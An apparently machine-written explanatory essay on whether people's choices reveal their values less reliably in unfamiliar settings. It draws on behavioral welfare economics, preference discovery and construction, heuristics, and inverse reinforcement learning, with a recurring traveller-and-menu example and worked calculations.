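# Do people reveal their values less reliably in unfamiliar situations?

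## What it means for a choice to reveal a value

Economists, governments and engineers who train AI systems on human behaviour all use people's choices as evidence of what they value. A shopper who takes pears when apples cost the same presumably likes pears better, and an observer can learn this without asking her. This inference seems safer when she has eaten both fruits many times than when a person has never encountered the options, does not know how the choice procedure works, or cannot foresee the consequences. Whether choices of the latter kind are poorer evidence of values, and by how much, depends partly on definitions and partly on facts.

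A traveller who cannot read the local language orders the one dish on a menu that she thinks she recognises, an omelette. Her choice has at least four possible explanations. She may like omelettes better than anything else the kitchen makes. She may not know what the other dishes are, and so be unable to compare them with the omelette. She may have misread the menu and ordered something else by mistake. Or she may follow a rule of ordering what she knows in every foreign restaurant, without considering how much she would enjoy the alternatives.

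The waiter sees the same menu and the same single order in all four cases, so he cannot tell them apart from that alone. If she ordered the omelette again the next evening, that would be evidence mainly against the possibility that she had misread the menu, since by then she would have seen what arrived.

Choices can also be consistent without revealing what a person values. Economists often check whether a single ranking of the options could have produced all of a person's choices. A traveller who always orders the most familiar dish passes that check, because her choices follow a ranking by familiarity. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine a more extreme case, a person whose choices are consistent but whose rule of thumb always leads him to minimise his own happiness. They also describe someone who receives the files of two job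 candidates in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading either. An observer would wrongly conclude that he thought candidate A was better.

Researchers have also studied the second explanation, that she did not know the other dishes. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay point out in *Revealed Attention* that inferring preferences from choices usually assumes the chooser considered everything available. A buyer who looks only at the first page of a listing and picks the best item there has not shown that she prefers it to an item on a later page. More data may not help much, because Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) show in *Limited attention and models of choice* that many quite different models of choice can be rewritten as models of a person who overlooks some of her options.

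People can agree completely about how someone chooses and still disagree about what she values. The economist Douglas Bernheim illustrated this in 2016 with an invented family quarrel. The family members all accept that people choose in two steps. They discard every option that scores below some threshold on a quantity *u*, then take the remaining option with the highest score on another quantity, *s*. Norman thinks that *u* measures enjoyment and *s* measures how noticeable an option is, so people take the most eye-catching of the acceptable options. Norma thinks it is the other way round. Their daughter thinks people care about both quantities and struggle to reconcile them. The three predict exactly the same choices but disagree about what would be good for the chooser.

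### Revealed preferences and values

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes a person's revealed preferences from her normative preferences, or values. Her revealed preference is the ranking of options that would make sense of her observed choices. Her normative preferences represent her actual interests, meaning what she would choose if she understood the options and their consequences and chose competently. The traveller's revealed preference favours the omelette on all four explanations, but only the first explanation guarantees that her values favour it too.

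Beshears and colleagues accept that what people choose often matches what they value, as when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, her choice may reveal confusion about risk as much as any taste for it. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund.

Not everyone accepts that people have values separate from their choices, which those choices could reveal accurately or inaccurately. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, argues that economists have no empirical grounds for talking about "true preference" and "bias". He imagines a competition winner who can take €100 for certain or an even chance of €250 or nothing. If she thinks of both prizes as gains, she may well gamble. If she thinks of the €100 as already hers, she may not want to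 risk it. Sugden thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these preferences is her real one.

The objection has force, though it is strongest against the idea that everyone has a complete ranking in her head. Values in the sense used here can be vague. Bernheim shares some of Sugden's doubts about true preferences, and he responds by accepting a range. If a person's well-informed choices put the value of an object at anything from $3 to $5, then owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her, and no further fact narrows it down. A traveller who misread a menu and got tripe when she expected an omelette was mistaken about what she ordered, which is different from choosing under one of two equally good framings.

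### When they come apart, and how to recover the values

Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which they expect revealed preferences and values to diverge: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices that trade off outcomes at different times. Most of their evidence comes from American retirement saving.

Passivity has a large effect. At four companies, between 25% and 43% of workers were in the savings plan six months after hiring when they had to sign up for it. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. The workers' views on saving are unlikely to have differed by that much. Complexity pushes people towards simple options and makes them misjudge the others. Across company plans, the proportion of money held in shares is 3.3 percentage points lower for every ten extra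 funds on the menu. As for marketing, funds that track the same index of 500 American companies charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, and differences in service do not explain the gap.

A person's choices can contradict each other depending on when she makes them. Suppose she gives future effort and benefits half the weight of present ones, and considers a task that takes 4 units of effort one day and brings a benefit of 6 units the next. Well in advance, she halves both numbers, sees a net gain of 1, and plans to do the task. On the day, the effort counts in full but the benefit still counts for half, so she sees a net loss of 1 and puts the task off. Her choices reveal two conflicting preferences, and we can't tell from the choices alone which one to respect.

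Limited personal experience, the condition that matters most here, leaves people with little feedback on their choices. People learn to return rented videos on time by paying a late fee. A middle-aged worker gets no comparable feedback on whether she is saving enough, and she can't simply copy earlier generations because their circumstances were different. People also learn little from the misfortunes of strangers. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, their employees lost retirement savings held in company stock, but workers at other firms hardly reduced their holdings of their own employers' stock.

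Beshears and colleagues do not conclude that economists should ignore choices. They give six ways of working back from behaviour to values, none of which they regard as sufficient alone:

- Structural estimation: write a model of behaviour that includes the errors, fit it to data, and state openly which of the fitted preferences deserve respect.
- Active decisions: take away the default and require people to state a choice.
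- Asymptotic choice: look at what people settle on after long experience, and give their early choices less weight.
- Aggregated revealed preferences: average over many people, in the hope that their errors cancel.
- Self-reported preferences: ask people, and take the answers as one more piece of evidence.
- Informed preferences: give extra weight to what knowledgeable people choose, provided they have no conflict of interest.

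The four questions in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later essay on law and policy, overlap a good deal with this list. They are about what people choose when they are informed, when they choose actively, when they are free of biases such as unrealistic optimism, and when their attention is not limited.

Asymptotic choice and informed preferences bear most directly on unfamiliar settings. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have held a card for at least four years. Beshears and colleagues take this decline as a sign that the early fees were mistakes, since someone who thought paying a bill late was worth $30 would keep doing it. Informed preferences are hard to produce because brief teaching barely changes behaviour. A two-page survey explaining that the employer would match their contributions did not get workers to join the retirement plan, even though,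 for those surveyed, staying out meant giving up free money.

Experience might change what a novice wants, whereas both methods assume that it reveals what she already wanted. Beshears and colleagues concede this about education that amounts to "marketing or brainwashing", but the worry also applies to ordinary acquired tastes. If a resident orders tripe every week after ten years in the country, that is weak evidence that the traveller would like it tonight.

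### The stages at which a choice can fail

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, divide a decision into stages. The chooser first works out which options exist and what each would lead to, which they call characterization. She then selects, and selecting involves both judgment, deciding which outcomes are better, and optimization, finding and taking the option that does best by that judgment. In their notation the best choice is the action *x*, from the available set *X*, that maximises

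u(F(· | x; I)).

Here *F* is the probability distribution over the consequences of doing *x*, given her information *I*, and *u* measures how good she considers such a distribution. Characterization fails if she uses the wrong set of options or the wrong *F*. Judgment fails if she applies another standard, *v*, instead of her own *u*. Optimization fails if she gets the options, *F* and *u* right but still does not pick the best option.

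The misread menu is a characterization failure. "Order what you know" is an optimization failure if the traveller could have worked out the other dishes from what she knew but didn't bother. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information and aims, and perfect skill at choosing, would choose differently. Ignorance alone doesn't make a choice improvable. A traveller who knows she can't read the menu, and who dislikes unpleasant surprises, may order exactly what such a planner would, yet her order reveals almost nothing about whether she would prefer the omelette or the stew if she had tasted both. A choice can therefore be poor evidence of values without being a bad choice. The reverse also happens, when someone picks the right option for the wrong reason.

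Of the three failures, judgment failure is the hardest to prove. Bernheim and colleagues use the example of a claim that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. A critic might show that the drinkers care about their health but never think about it, hold false beliefs about the risks, or don't grasp how those risks could affect the length and quality of their lives. Any of these would be good evidence that they drink too much, but it would be evidence of a characterization failure, because it concerns what the drinkers misunderstand or overlook. If a drinker knows all the consequences and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, the critic has no further fact to offer and simply disagrees with her.

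Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, therefore refuse to count an objection to someone's aims as evidence of a mistake. They also warn that analysts can easily reason in a circle, identifying errors as choices that conflict with true preferences and inferring those preferences from choices that contain no errors. To avoid this, they call a choice a mistake only if the person chooses differently when the menu or its presentation changes, and a misunderstanding affects the first choice but not the second. If the traveller misread the menu and orders the stew once someone translates it, the analyst can conclude that her first order was a mistake without knowing her tastes beforehand.

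Optimization failure lies somewhere in between. A person may understand every option but consider only a few, or she may settle for a rough guess at her own tastes because consulting them is tiring. Questions about her understanding would detect neither problem, and economists' broader tests for choices that could be improved conflict with one another.

### What exactly is unfamiliar

Another of Bernheim's examples helps separate kinds of unfamiliarity. Norma must pick one of two closed boxes. The red one holds apples and the yellow one pears, but she misremembers and thinks the yellow one holds bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she takes the yellow box and gets the fruit she likes least. She knows which fruits she prefers, but not what outcome her action, taking a box, will lead to. If the boxes were open, her choice would be good evidence of her values, provided,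 Bernheim adds, that she was familiar enough with each fruit to know what eating it is like.

That proviso concerns unfamiliarity with the goods themselves, which opening the boxes does not remove. Similarly, a traveller can learn from a translated menu that the third dish is tripe in broth, but if she has never eaten tripe, she still has to guess whether she would like it.

People can also be new to the procedure for choosing. Someone may have eaten apples all her life but never have taken part in an experiment that asks her to name a price for one. The experimenter then draws a second price at random and sells her the apple only if her price is at least as high. If she treats this as haggling and names a low figure, her answer is a poor guide to what the apple is worth to her.

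Economists who study learning make a similar distinction. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, distinguish "institutional learning" about objective circumstances from "value learning" about one's own tastes. *Preference Discovery*, a later paper, deals only with value learning and assumes that people already know the objective features of every good. Learning a procedure and learning how actions lead to outcomes are both institutional learning, but they are worth separating because a person can master a savings plan's enrolment form in an afternoon and wait forty years to find out what her answers led to.

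### Random and systematic error

An error's effect on the evidence depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose a hundred travellers can only partly read the menu, and their mistakes favour no particular dish. Any one order is weak evidence, but the mistakes tend to cancel, so the dish they like best will probably still be ordered most often. Beshears and colleagues recommend averaging on the same assumption, that choices equal the best choice plus noise that averages close to zero. The average is then informative even though the individual choices are not.

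Now suppose that all hundred travellers order the omelette, the one dish they recognise. Their orders would be overwhelming evidence that they like omelettes best, which may be false, and another thousand customers doing the same would only strengthen that evidence. Collecting more of the same data can make up for random error, which weakens the evidence, but not for systematic error, which makes it point to the wrong value. Beshears and colleagues suspect that workers' holdings of their employer's stock reflect systematic error.

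But an observer who understands a systematic error can correct for it. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes a person who wrongly believes that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after six heads in a row. After six heads, she arranges to receive blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she arranges the opposite. An observer who assumed her beliefs were correct could not tell from this which berry she prefers. An observer who knows about her fallacy can infer that she prefers blueberries, because she keeps assigning them to the outcome she thinks is likelier. Similarly, a waiter who knows that foreigners order what they recognise will not infer much when they order omelettes, but he will pay attention when one of them orders something else. How far such corrections can go is a question for formal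 models of the chooser, and the corrections depend on the observer having the right model.

### Less reliable than what, and for whom

Choices can be unreliable guides to values even in familiar settings. Four of the five conditions that Beshears and colleagues list can hold in a place where someone has worked for twenty years. For example, an employee may know her office very well but never have changed her default savings rate. Testing whether unfamiliarity makes choices less reliable requires comparing the same person's choices in two settings that differ in how well she knows the goods, the procedure, or the way actions lead to outcomes, and are otherwise as alike as possible. Studies rarely manage this. Some compare novices with experts, who may have different values to begin with, and others follow people as they gain experience, which may change their tastes.

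How much a choice reveals about a person's values also depends on who is choosing and who is observing. In a new city, an experienced traveller may have ways of finding a good dinner that a first-time tourist lacks, even though neither has seen the menu before. For an observer, a choice is informative to the extent that it should change his estimate of the chooser's values, given everything else he knows. A waiter who sees the tourist struggle with the menu before ordering an omelette can give her order less weight as evidence of what she likes. A tourist board that has only the restaurant's receipts cannot make that adjustment, and will count her as a visitor who came for an omelette.

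## Theories of why unfamiliar choices might mislead

A traveller's order in an unfamiliar restaurant may be a poor guide to her values because she hasn't yet found out what she likes, because she has no settled liking for any of the dishes, or because she is following a rule that works at home but fails there. Researchers have developed these possibilities into theories of discovered preference, constructed preference and ecological rationality, respectively. The theories differ on whether she has a ranking of the dishes for an observer to find, and on how he should treat her order.

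### Discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He thought that people have coherent and stable preferences but must discover them, much as they discover facts about the world. He described three stages. People without experience choose impulsively and short-sightedly, and their choices may be erratic or biased. With practice, and with something at stake, they choose in a more considered way that takes account of their circumstances. In the last stage, they also allow for other people choosing in a considered way, which matters especially in markets and committees. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that biases can influence people who face unfamiliar tasks, but sufficient incentives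 and experience bring their choices into line with their underlying preferences.

If Plott is right, an observer should give little weight to early choices and wait for later ones. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) describes a more gradual version of this idea, in which choices depend on how much time or effort a person can spend examining the options. If she can spend none, her preferences don't influence her choices, so an observer learns nothing about them. If she can spend plenty, she always picks what she likes best, and an observer learns her ranking but not how strongly she feels. In between, she makes mistakes, but fewer when she likes one option much more than the other, so an observer can learn something about the strength of her preferences from how often she makes mistakes.

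Waiting helps only if people eventually get the experience they need, and Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) argue in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* that they often won't. Their model, which they presented earlier in *Preference Discovery*, makes learning as easy as possible. A person has fixed tastes and knows which goods she has not tried. She learns exactly how much she likes a good as soon as she consumes a minimum amount of it, and she never forgets. In each period she has the same income and chooses from a random selection of goods plus a standby, such as bread, whose value she already knows.

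Even under these conditions, trying something new costs her whatever she would otherwise have had. Let *U* be the most enjoyment she can expect this period, given her current beliefs about her tastes. Let *U*ᵢ be the most she can expect if she first sets aside enough money for a minimum taste of an untried good *i*. Let φᵢ be what she can expect to gain, from the next period onwards, by knowing how much she likes *i*, and let δ be the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. She will try an unpromising good only if

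U − Uᵢ < δφᵢ.

The gain from learning is never negative, because she need never have the good again if she dislikes it. But the gain is limited, and can be outweighed by what she must give up to taste the good. This result depends on there being a minimum taste, which Delaney and colleagues call a "nibble". If she could learn whether she liked apples from an atom of apple on her tongue, she would give up almost nothing by tasting, and she would learn about everything she came across.

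Suppose the traveller eats one dish each evening, and an omelette is always worth 5 to her. She has never tried the restaurant's stew or tripe. She expects the stew to be worth 8, but it is really worth 4. She thinks the tripe has a one-in-three chance of being worth 7 and will otherwise be worth 1, an average of 3. It is really worth 7. Her guess is 4 too high for the stew and 4 too low for the tripe, so her errors average zero.

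On the first evening she orders the stew, because 8 is more than 5, and finds out that it is worth only 4. If she ordered the tripe on the second evening, she would expect to enjoy her meal 5 − 3 = 2 less than if she ordered the omelette. But there is a one-in-three chance that the tripe beats the omelette by 2, so trying it would gain her an average of two-thirds on each later evening. Even if she cares about later evenings as much as tonight, the tripe is worth trying only if she has more than three evenings left after this one. If she is staying four nights, she has only two left, so she orders omelettes until she goes home.

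She has now corrected her error about the stew but not the one about the tripe, so her errors average −2. People try what they expect to like and find out when they are wrong, but they have no such reason to try what they expect to dislike. For this reason, Delaney and colleagues expect people to become more pessimistic about untried goods as they get older. *Preference Discovery* reports an experiment with invented fruits worth between 50 and 80 points, in which the average error went from about zero to −2 over twenty rounds.

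Small changes to the example make a large difference. If the kitchen serves tripe only one evening in four, tripe is worth trying only if she has more than twelve further evenings there. If she thinks it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being worth 7 and is otherwise worth exactly 3, her average guess hardly changes, but she needs more than 98 further evenings. If the stew had been worth 8, she would never have tried the tripe, because it could not have been better. In general, Delaney and colleagues show that people are less likely to learn their taste for a good if they are poor, impatient, averse to risk or near the end of their lives, or if the good is rare or expensive. Several of these conditions are more common among disadvantaged people, so their choices may be an especially poor guide to how much they would like things they have never had.

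An observer would see the traveller switch once from stew to omelettes and then stick with them. He could rightly infer that she prefers omelettes to stew, but not that she prefers them to tripe, which she has never tried. Her consistency doesn't show that she knows her own tastes, because anyone who stops trying new things will look consistent. Asymptotic choice, the method of trusting what people settle on, is therefore safe only for comparing goods that a person has tried. When she has always avoided something, an observer should give her refusals little weight and suspect that she would like it more than she expects.

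This model assumes that tasting one good teaches a person nothing about any other. Cooke's *Preference discovery and experimentation* (2017) allows a person's beliefs about her tastes to be correlated, so that enjoying kidneys could make her think she is more likely to enjoy tripe. People would then try some goods they would otherwise neglect, but only those that resemble something they were already willing to eat.

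An observer can partly test whether someone is discovering her tastes by looking at the order of her choices. Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, illustrate this with travellers who are new to Indian food. Two of their examples contain the same four menus and the same choice from each, in different orders:

| Meal | First traveller's menu | Chooses | Second traveller's menu | Chooses |
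|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dahl, paneer, dosa | paneer | paneer, dosa | paneer |
| 2 | dahl, paneer | dahl | dahl, dosa | dahl |
| 3 | paneer, dosa | paneer | dahl, paneer, dosa | paneer |
| 4 | dahl, dosa | dahl | dahl, paneer | dahl |

Each traveller picked paneer over dahl once and dahl over paneer once. The first traveller had tried neither dish when she chose paneer, so she may have found out later which she liked. The second had already eaten both by her third meal. She then chose paneer over dahl and reversed her choice at the next meal, which discovery can't explain. Ferreira and Gravel prove that choices fit the basic discovery model exactly when a person chooses consistently among things she has already tried.

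They also give a stricter test for people who start out with expectations. Such a person should change a dish's place in her ranking only after tasting it. Suppose she has eaten paneer and chooses it over untried dahl, then dahl over untried dosa, and then dosa over paneer. She passes the basic test, because she has never chosen between two dishes she had tried. But she fails the stricter one, because her choices form a circle and she has learned nothing new about paneer or dosa.

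These tests can rule out discovery, but they can't show that it is complete. Someone who never orders the same dish twice cannot fail the basic test. The traveller who would love tripe but never orders it also passes, because her choices among the dishes she has tried are consistent.

### Constructed preferences

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic argues that when people choose between important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, houses or surgical treatments, they often have no existing ranking of them. They construct one when asked, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind, so their choice may not reveal a preference they already had. Slovic illustrates this with a joke about a baseball umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them, a view he thinks is close to the truth about preferences.

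Most of his evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one such study in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each was worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of the people who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the riskier one.

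Someone who answers like this can lose money without gambling. An experimenter could sell her the riskier bet at the price she puts on it, let her swap it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and then buy the safer bet back at the lower price she puts on that one. In a related study, some people stuck to their answers and lost money this way.

People sometimes choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. This is probably because people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets give the odds more weight. The prize is an easy starting point because it and the price are both sums of money. When Slovic and two colleagues used non-cash prizes, such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of these reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

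Plott himself had tried to eliminate preference reversals. In 1979 he and David Grether listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly when they know the experimenters are psychologists. They designed experiments to address these, but to their surprise the reversals remained.

A reversal shows that a single fixed ranking did not produce both answers, but the person may still have a ranking. A defender of discovery can reply that naming a selling price for a bet is unfamiliar, and that with practice people would learn to set prices that matched their choices. Later experimenters eliminated reversals in markets that combined repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency. This result fits both theories, because people who lose money whenever they contradict themselves have a reason to become consistent whether or not they had a ranking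 to begin with.

If the traveller has no ranking of tripe and stew, her order can't be an inaccurate measure of one. "Less reliable" must then mean something else, perhaps that her answer is less stable and she would have ordered differently if the waiter had asked her to rate the dishes instead of picking one. People's valuations of the environment are often unstable in this way. When Slovic and colleagues asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer.

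It could also mean that she reached her answer by a poor process. Slovic prefers this reading. He and two colleagues recommend that people who run environmental policy surveys take respondents through the considerations one at a time and help them build a view they can defend. They compare this work to that of architects rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

An observer who accepts this theory has no reason to wait for the traveller's true tastes to emerge. He should ask her the question in several ways and, if her answers differ, report the range. He also must accept that his questions influence her answers. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised this problem about informed consent in medicine. If the way a doctor explains the treatments helps create the patient's preference, leaving the decision to the patient does not simply respect a preference she already had.

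It is less plausible that people construct their preferences for things they buy every week. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take the middle position that people construct their preferences when they are new to something and develop stable ones with experience. Their example is a man shopping for his first pushchair. He notices that some are heavier than others, but doesn't know whether to want a heavy one, which might be steadier, or a light one, which might be easier to steer. A mother who has owned a heavy one looks only at light ones.

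This resembles discovery, but the mother's first purchase may have affected what she ended up wanting. If she was discovering a taste she already had, she would have reached the same preference after starting with a light pushchair, provided she tried both kinds. If she was constructing a taste, starting with a light pushchair might have left her equally sure that she wanted a heavy one. Her choice would then be good evidence of what she values now but poor evidence of what she valued before she had children.

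### Ecological rationality

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott's hypothesis uses psychology only to explain mistakes and treats accurate choices as needing no explanation. Sugden recounts Kahneman's comparison with eyesight, in which people overestimate distances in fog because they take blur as a sign that something is far away. The same habit explains why they judge distances accurately in clear air, so someone who studied only the errors would not understand the errors or the accuracy.

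Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, had made a similar point by comparing the mind's computational abilities and the structure of the environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Nobody can explain how scissors cut by looking at only one blade. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed this into the idea of ecological rationality. On their view, how well a heuristic (a simple decision rule that uses little information) performs depends on how well it fits the structure of the environment.

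Their best-known heuristic, take-the-best, is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on something the chooser can't observe directly, using cues she can observe. She checks the cues in order, from most to least valid. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer in the cases where it points to either. She goes by the first cue on which the two things differ and ignores the rest.

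Suppose the traveller wants the better food and has to pick between two restaurants that she has never visited. Over the years she has learned three cues in her home town, and she now goes abroad:

| Cue | Favours | Validity at home | Validity abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of diners at eight o'clock | the fuller restaurant | 90% | 50% |
| Length of the menu | the shorter menu | 75% | 75% |
| Distance from the station | the restaurant further away | 60% | 60% |

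At home, the Bell is full at eight, has a long menu and stands next to the station. The Anchor is half empty, has a short menu and is on the other side of town. She picks the Bell because it has more diners, and ignores the other two cues, which both favour the Anchor. She would make the same choice if she weighed all the evidence. The number of diners has a validity of 90%, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the Bell. The other cues give odds of 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 in favour of the Anchor, or 4.5 to 1 combined if the cues go wrong independently of each other. All three together therefore favour the Bell by 2 to 1. Because each cue here outweighs all the later ones combined, take-the-best always gives the same answer as weighing everything.

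In the foreign city, local people eat at ten. Most diners at eight are other visitors, who know no more than she does, so a full restaurant is no more likely to be good. Given a similar pair of restaurants, she follows the same rule and chooses the full one by the station. The two cues that are still informative favour the other restaurant by 4.5 to 1, so in pairs like this she picks the worse restaurant about four times in five.

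Suppose the city's tourist office has a record of where she ate on ten such evenings. Every time, she went to a full restaurant with a long menu near the station. If the office's analysts assume she knew which restaurant had the better food, they will conclude that she cares more about crowds than about food. They might then advise the city to encourage large restaurants around the station. But she cares about crowds only as a sign of good cooking.

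Records from her home town would not have helped observers tell whether she liked crowds or used them as a sign of good food, because either motive would have led her to the fuller restaurant. Confusing the two would do less damage at home, though, because the fuller restaurant was usually the one she would have wanted. For an observer who sees only where she went, a choice she based on the number of diners is 9 to 1 evidence at home that the restaurant suited her better, but no evidence either way abroad.

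On this theory, a choice's reliability depends on whether the person's cues still work, and the newness of a place is only a rough guide to that. Her rule would work on her first night in the foreign city if people there also ate at eight, but it would fail in her home town, even after twenty years there, if people started eating at ten. Using few cues may even help a newcomer. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that take-the-best often predicted new cases as well as statistical methods that used every cue, partly because those methods also pick up chance patterns in small samples. An observer should therefore ask which cues a person is relying on and how well they work where she is now, which takes more knowledge than counting how often she has made the choice.

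### What would tell the theories apart

The theories predict different effects of practice. Plott's hypothesis predicts that decisions improve when people repeat them, see the results and have a reason to think about them. *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* applies this to gambles, where people should become more sensitive to the probabilities. Greater consistency alone would not confirm that people are discovering their preferences, since people who construct a preference can remember it and repeat it. A more informative experiment would give two similar groups different first experiences, then let both try everything. If people discover their preferences, the groups should end up with similar rankings. If they construct them, each group could become consistent but still disagree with the other. If they rely on a cue that no longer works, repetition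 without informative results would leave both groups making the same mistake, perhaps more quickly.

Ordinary feedback may not help the traveller much under any of the theories, because she learns only about the option she chose. She can learn that the full restaurant is mediocre without learning that the half-empty one is better. A free meal at the half-empty restaurant would be more revealing. In Delaney and colleagues' model, she would learn only how much she likes that restaurant. If she has been using take-the-best, one good meal there might lead her to doubt the cue, and she would then choose differently among restaurants she had never visited.

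If people discover their preferences, rewording the same options should affect beginners most, and the effect should fade as they gain experience. If people construct their preferences, rewording should keep affecting them wherever they have not yet formed a view. If someone uses a heuristic, rewording matters when it changes which cue she notices first. For example, a guidebook that listed the length of the menu before the number of diners could lead a reader to choose a different restaurant without changing her tastes.

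Another test is to show people that they have given different answers to the same question. In emails to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman described doing this informally. People who imagine losing a theatre ticket often say they wouldn't buy another, though they would still buy one after losing the same amount of cash. When he asked about the lost ticket first and the lost cash second, people often switched to buying, but when he reversed the order, they stuck with buying, as though they recognised it as the better answer. People responded differently to a problem about saving lives, which he described once in terms of lives saved and once in terms of lives lost. When he showed them their conflicting answers, they were dumbfounded and could not say which to keep.

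## Formal models of inferring goals from an unskilled person

An observer can infer a traveller's tastes by asking which tastes would explain what she orders. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is, and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well. In IRL, the observer starts with the behaviour and works back to the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they meant IRL to be used for modelling how people and animals learn and for giving machines goals. They also noted that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a list of what to do in every situation.

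These algorithms looked for a reward function under which the person's behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin. That works badly for someone who makes mistakes, so most later work uses the Boltzmann rule, which allows for them:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a).

Here P(a) is the probability that she takes action *a*, and the value of an action includes the value of whatever it leads to later. The rationality coefficient β describes how consistently she picks the better option. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β rises, she gets closer to always choosing the best option. Between these extremes, she makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. Economists call the same formula multinomial logit, and it underlies the model of gradual preference discovery.

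If unfamiliarity simply lowers β, an observer can calculate how much less a choice in an unfamiliar setting should count.

### How much a novice's choice is worth

Suppose the observer knows that one of two options, A and B, is better for her by one unit, and he starts out thinking each is equally likely to be the better one. If A is better, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). If B is better, she picks A by mistake with probability 1/(1 + e^β). The first probability is e^β times the second, so each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by e^β, and each choice of B divides them by e^β.

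She sometimes chooses wrongly, so the observer learns less on average than this factor suggests. A correct choice adds β to the natural logarithm of the odds, and a mistaken one subtracts β. The average gain per choice is therefore β times the difference between her chances of being right and wrong, or β·tanh(β/2).

| | Expert (β = 2) | Novice (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the better option | 88% | 55% |
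| Factor by which one choice changes the odds | 7.4 | 1.22 |
| Average evidence per choice | 1.52 | 0.020 |
| Choices for the average evidence to reach odds of 100 to 1 | about 3 | about 231 |

One choice by the expert therefore provides about as much evidence as 76 by the novice. The gap is so large because a low β means both that the novice is right less often and that the observer can infer less from each choice. When β is small, the evidence per choice is roughly β²/2, so someone with half the β provides a quarter of the evidence. Even so, an observer who sees enough of the novice's choices can learn as much as he would from an expert.

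This calculation assumes that the observer knows β and that her mistakes are random. The observer needs to know β because it and value appear in the Boltzmann rule only multiplied together. Someone who picks A 55% of the time could be a poor chooser who strongly prefers A or a good chooser who only slightly prefers it.

### A false belief about the buttons

Now suppose she chooses by pressing one of two buttons, and the goods go to her home, so she won't see what she ordered until she gets back. She likes A one unit more than B. The left button orders B, but she believes it orders A. She is otherwise an expert, with β at 2, so she presses the left button about nine times out of ten.

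An observer who assumes that she understands the buttons will count nine choices of B and one of A. That difference of eight gives odds of e^16, or about nine million to one, that she prefers B. He is wrong, and watching her press the buttons another hundred times will only make him more confident.

Her consistency makes this worse. If she had held the same false belief but had a β of 0.2, and the observer had known how inconsistent she was, ten presses would hardly have changed his mind. A high β makes her choices good evidence of what she is trying to do, but that is evidence of her values only if she is right about what her actions lead to. Her mistake about the buttons is a failure at the characterization stage of the decision, whereas β describes failures at the optimization stage.

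He could protect himself by allowing for some chance, say one in ten whatever her tastes, that she has the buttons the wrong way round. Her presses would then fit two explanations equally well: she likes B and understands the buttons, or she likes A and has them confused. Seeing more presses can't help him tell these apart, so his confidence that she likes B can never exceed the nine-to-one odds he started with. To do better, he has to find out what she believes about the buttons.

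### Estimating skill and goals together

When mistakes are random, an observer who doesn't know someone's skill can estimate it from the same choices he uses to infer her goals. Suppose she likes either A or B better by one unit, her β is either 2 (skilled) or 0.2 (unskilled), and he starts out considering all four combinations equally likely. If she picks A nine times out of ten, he should be 94% sure that she is skilled and 99% sure that she likes A better. If she picks A six times out of ten, he should be 95% sure that she is unskilled and only 62% sure that she likes A better. If he had assumed that she was skilled, he would have been 98% sure that she likes A better.

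Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, applied this idea to people steering a robot. They define expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best serve one's own objective, so a person can be an expert at pursuing an unusual goal. Their β is low for experts, the opposite of the convention used here, so the coefficients given here are the reciprocals of theirs.

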